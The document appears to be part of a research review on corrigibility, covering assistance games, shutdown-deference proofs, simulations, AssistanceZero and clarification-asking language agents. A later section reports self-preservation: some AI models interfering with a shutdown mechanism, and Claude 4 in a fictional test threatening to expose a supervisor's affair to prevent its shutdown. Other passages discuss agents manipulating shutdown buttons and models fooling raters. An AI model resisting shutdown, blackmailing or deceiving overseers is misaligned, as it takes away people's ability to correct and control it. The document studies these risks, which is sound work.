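
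### Learning the right preferences and accepting correction

Yudkowsky's argument involves two questions: whether the machine will learn the right preferences, and whether it will accept correction if it has not.

If the machine's prior includes people's real preferences and it interprets their behaviour correctly, its eventual refusal to shut down may not be a problem. In the numerical example, people are better off if it stays on. A more intelligent machine should also be less likely to be wrong about this, and one that expects to act for a very long time loses little by learning thoroughly first. A thousand years is only a millionth of a billion years. On this view, the problem of fully updated deference results from a bad prior and adds no new difficulty.

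This defence leaves designers with the hard part, which is writing a prior and a model of human behaviour that lead to the right answer. More evidence will not correct a machine that misinterprets it. If a machine assumes that people always choose what they prefer, watching an addict will make it increasingly sure that he prefers the drug to his health. Many researchers became interested in corrigibility because they expected to make mistakes like this and wanted a way to recover from them. Uncertainty about preferences does not guarantee that they can recover, because whether the machine accepts correction depends on the same prior.

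Uncertainty could still be useful for a time. A machine may have much left to learn, and while it still defers, researchers could improve its prior as they learn more about how people make decisions. But they would need the machine's cooperation. Arbital argues that a machine has the same reason to resist a new prior as a new objective, if it can predict that the new prior would lead it to different conclusions.

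Russell's case is therefore strongest on the first question, because he gives a plausible account of how a machine could come to serve people well without anyone having to write down what they want. Yudkowsky's is strongest on the second, because it assumes only that the machine has learned the wrong thing and expects to do well by acting on it.

### Ranking correction above the task

If uncertainty cannot guarantee that a machine will accept correction, designers could make it value correction directly. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the machine five separate scores. In order of importance, they reward it for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing its task.

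The machine maximizes a weighted sum of these scores, with weights α₁ to α₅. Waiting for the human scores +1 and acting without permission scores −1, so acting without permission costs it 2α₁. Nayebi requires that

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

where B is the largest payoff the task can give. This makes the cost of disobedience greater than anything the machine could gain through lies, side effects and better results on its task combined. In a single round, the best policy is always to wait for the human. It remains the best policy however much the machine has learned about her preferences, and also when it has private information, which can lead an ordinary assistant to bypass her.

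A machine that always waits may not be useful. It could become like Freedman and Gleave's household robot, which asks before touching a cushion. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible machine can still do more harm than good. To guarantee a benefit, he assumes that shutting down does no harm on average and that the human stops the machine whenever she should expect its action to be worse than shutdown.

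Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, and to machines that have learned the five scores with some error. However, the theorem's conditions can hold only if the machine values a reward one round away at less than a ninth of the same reward now. Such a machine gives little weight to the long-term gains that Yudkowsky's argument depends on. Designers would also need reliable ways to measure honesty and side effects. Nayebi says that current measures work over the length of a chat, but that extending them to agents that use tools for hours will require richer data.

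Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, keep Russell's principle that machines should be uncertain about human preferences and add to it. They argue first that machines should allow for incomplete preferences, where a person can't rank two options. For example, someone choosing between a better-paid job and one nearer her family might find neither better overall. If researchers make her choose, she may pick one job today and the other next week.

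When a person has to choose between options she cannot compare, a machine that assumes she has a complete ranking will treat her inconsistent answers as mistakes, which weakens its reason to defer to her. Letting her say that the options are incomparable makes her answers consistent again and restores that reason. Benavoli and colleagues criticize the usual way of training AI systems on human preferences because it forces people to pick a winner. But allowing incomplete preferences does not solve the problem of full updating, because in their model a machine with no uncertainty left still never defers to a person who makes mistakes.

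Benavoli and colleagues handle shutdown separately, by ranking obedience to a shutdown instruction above every task. The machine compares its options by obedience first, and by their value for the task only if they tie, so no number of tasks can outweigh the instruction. A fixed bonus for obeying would not be enough. If obeying is worth 100 and each task is worth 30, a machine that can complete four more tasks by ignoring the instruction will ignore it. The term "non-Archimedean" in the title refers to values too large for any quantity of lesser ones to match.

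The machine gets the same top score for obeying an instruction to shut down as for obeying an instruction to stay on, so it has no reason to disobey either. But it may get more done if nobody tells it to shut down. A machine that plans ahead could therefore try to influence which instruction it receives. Benavoli and colleagues do not model decisions over time, and they acknowledge that an agent might accept a worse outcome now so that it can manipulate the shutdown button later.

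## What experiments and present AI systems show

In 2017 Russell and his Berkeley colleagues published two small simulations of machines that learn what people want. One tested how a robot should treat people's orders, and the other tested how it should treat the objective its designer gives it.

### Early simulations

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses orders to infer what the human wants. In each round, the human orders one of ten actions. An action's value to her depends on ten features, each weighted by how much she cares about it. Her orders are usually good, but she makes mistakes. The inferring robot estimates her weights from all her orders so far and takes the action that scores best under that estimate, whether or not she ordered it.

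When the inferring robot had the right model of the human, it earned more for her than the obedient robot because it could disregard her mistakes. It also obeyed her less as it learned, until it followed an order only when no other action was better. When she made more mistakes, the robot learned more slowly but eventually gained more by overruling her. This loss of deference follows from Yudkowsky's argument, although here it benefits the human.

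A robot whose model left out some features the person cared about disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes did worse than the obedient robot. For example, a robot that chooses routes only by time and distance would treat an order to take the scenic coast road as a mistake. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary, but still learned to outperform the obedient robot.

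Milli and colleagues also found a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders while checking whether its model can explain each one. If too many orders make no sense under any preferences the model allows, it keeps obeying. In the simulation, this check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen later results when none were. The check partly remedies a misspecified prior, but the robot obeys because of a rule its designers added, which its uncertainty about preferences would not have produced.

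Designers also make mistakes when they specify rewards. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) had a robot treat its stated reward as evidence about the reward its designer intended. In their example, the designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass and forgets that it might meet lava. A robot that optimizes her stated reward literally may drive through the lava.

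The other robot assumes only that her reward works well on the maps she had in mind. Those maps had no lava, so a heavy penalty for lava would not have changed behaviour there. The robot can therefore infer her preferences about grass from the reward she chose, but not her preferences about lava.

This uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. A robot that maximizes average reward would act on its average estimate of the reward, as the paperclip machine did, and might still take a shortcut across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot score each step by the lowest of several plausible rewards, and it went around the lava.

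Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot avoided lava reliably when its sensors could distinguish the types of terrain. It did less well when it relied on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets to label the ground. Its caution would also make it avoid a giant pot of gold if its designer had never mentioned gold. The researchers expected that robots would eventually need to ask their designers about such cases, which this robot could not do.

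### AssistanceZero

Earlier researchers had solved assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues developed AssistanceZero, the first method to solve large ones, and tested it in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The assistant tries to help a person build a house from a plan that it cannot see. There are more than 10^400 possible goals. Each correct change to a block earns both players one point, and each incorrect change loses them one.

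PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed to train an assistant that could help build a house without being given the plan. An assistant that does not yet know the plan puts most of its blocks in the wrong place, so PPO learned to build almost nothing. After extensive tuning, its best version built about 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero in the same test.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules and what counts as winning. An assistant knows neither the person's goal nor what she will do next, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both. From the history of the game, the network estimates:

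- the probability of each type of block at every position in the finished house;
- the probability of each action the person might take next;
- which actions the assistant should consider;
- how much reward is still to come.

The assistant uses these estimates to plan. It simulates an action, draws the person's response from the predicted probabilities, and averages the reward over the houses she might be building. It repeats this for many sequences of moves and favours the actions that give the best results. During training, the network improves by comparing its predictions with the person's actual plan and moves.

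Such an assistant holds back when it is uncertain. If it is 90% sure that a stone block belongs in an empty space, placing one earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points on average. If it is only 40% sure, placing one earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, so it does better to wait and watch. In another test, a version of AssistanceZero without memory of earlier moves contributed nothing to the house.

The assistant practised with a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues created the simulation by recording five people over 18 building sessions, training a model to imitate them, and combining it with planning. They also tried models based on the assumption that people build almost perfectly. These models predicted real people's actions poorly, and the assistants trained with them were the least helpful. This supports Russell's warning about machines designed on the assumption that people are rational.

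Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that they trained in ways similar to current AI products. The autocomplete assistant predicts what the person will do next and does it for her when it is confident, much as coding tools complete a programmer's line. The imitation assistant starts from the same model and then learns to copy an expert human helper. Each worked with the simulated person on 1,000 houses:

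| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The experiments did not include full reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly because raters would struggle to judge a single action, such as a step to the left, on its own.

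Sixteen people then built houses alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. The order varied, and they did not know which helper they had. On a five-point scale, they rated the helpfulness of the imitation assistant at 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone.

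Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it built walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and broke the rest, as Russell's theory predicts.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured only how helpful the assistant was. They did not count how often it accepted corrections, and the game had no off switch. The training and test houses also came from the same collection, so the assistant's prior suited the task. The experiment therefore does not show how an assistant would respond to correction if its prior excluded what the person wanted.

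In the PPO experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues tried to make learning easier by rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead. The assistant doesn't have that incentive when it and the person share the same payoff.

### How language models differ

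Most current AI assistants are language models. Developers first train them to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and often then to produce answers that people rate highly. None of these steps requires the model to keep a list of possible human preferences with a probability for each.

The incentives differ too. In an assistance game, the machine does well only if the person gets what she wants, whereas a model trained on ratings does well if the rater approves, even if the answer fooled them. Laidlaw and colleagues add that raters usually judge one reply at a time, which discourages clarifying questions because their benefit comes later in the conversation.

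*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents built on language models do not reliably track their uncertainty about what users want. It cites evidence that models make confident assumptions early in a conversation and then fail to recover from them. Language models have not been built to act on uncertainty about human preferences, so whether they accept or resist shutdown does not directly test Russell's principle.

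Schlatter and colleagues (2026) found that some leading AI models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while finishing a task. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Training on human ratings may not reduce this resistance. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which models with more of this training expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown.

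In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) warns against reading too much into Schlatter's result. The result comes from a single task in which carrying on did no significant harm, and only one of the 13 models often kept resisting after users told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting once they were told how to comply or why the shutdown was happening.

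The models that resisted shutdown had a task to finish, like Russell's coffee robot. But they had also received conflicting instructions, and the DeepMind result suggests that some of them misjudged which instruction mattered more. An assistance-game machine would treat the shutdown request as further evidence of what the person wanted.

### Language-model agents with explicit uncertainty

Researchers have recently begun to give language-model agents explicit probabilities for users' possible goals, which ordinary training leaves out. Ma and colleagues adapted assistance games to conversations in which people work out what they want as they go. For example, someone might ask for cake ingredients, then decide on a vanilla cake for 12, then rule out dairy. The agent updates a list of possible goals, estimates how likely each one is, and can ask about those it is unsure of. In shopping, household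 and coding tasks, it matched users' wishes better than agents that did not track goals explicitly.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had agents ask a question only if the expected improvement in the result outweighed the burden on the user. A correct medical diagnosis was worth 10 points and a correct guess in an animal game was worth 1. If a question would raise the chance of a right answer from 60% to 80%, it would add an average of 2 points for the diagnosis but only 0.2 for the game. With half a point deducted for asking, the agent should ask only about the diagnosis. Across four kinds of task with varying penalties for asking, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 comparisons.

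*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on asking clarifying questions. Its agent, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose several interpretations of a request and score how well each fits the conversation. Before asking a question, it simulates the user's possible answers and estimates how much each would improve its next action. It then compares asking with acting immediately, as the hotel assistant does in Russell's example.

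In one test, agents prepared meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an agent that always asked, so its advantage came from choosing useful questions and using the answers well.

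The users in these tests were language models, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that trials with real people are an important next step. The tests measured whether an agent asks for guidance, which is easier to accept than an order to stop.

In a test with ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed less clarification overall with users who could correct a wrong answer afterwards, while the other methods needed more. Acting first makes sense when the user can fix a mistake with just one more message. But if the designer underestimated the harm of an irreversible mistake, the same calculation could lead an agent to act when it should have asked.

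Ordinary reasoning models did not make this trade-off well. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4 mini reason for longer before replying, it asked for very little clarification, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. It seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve its answer, not to check whether it had understood the question.
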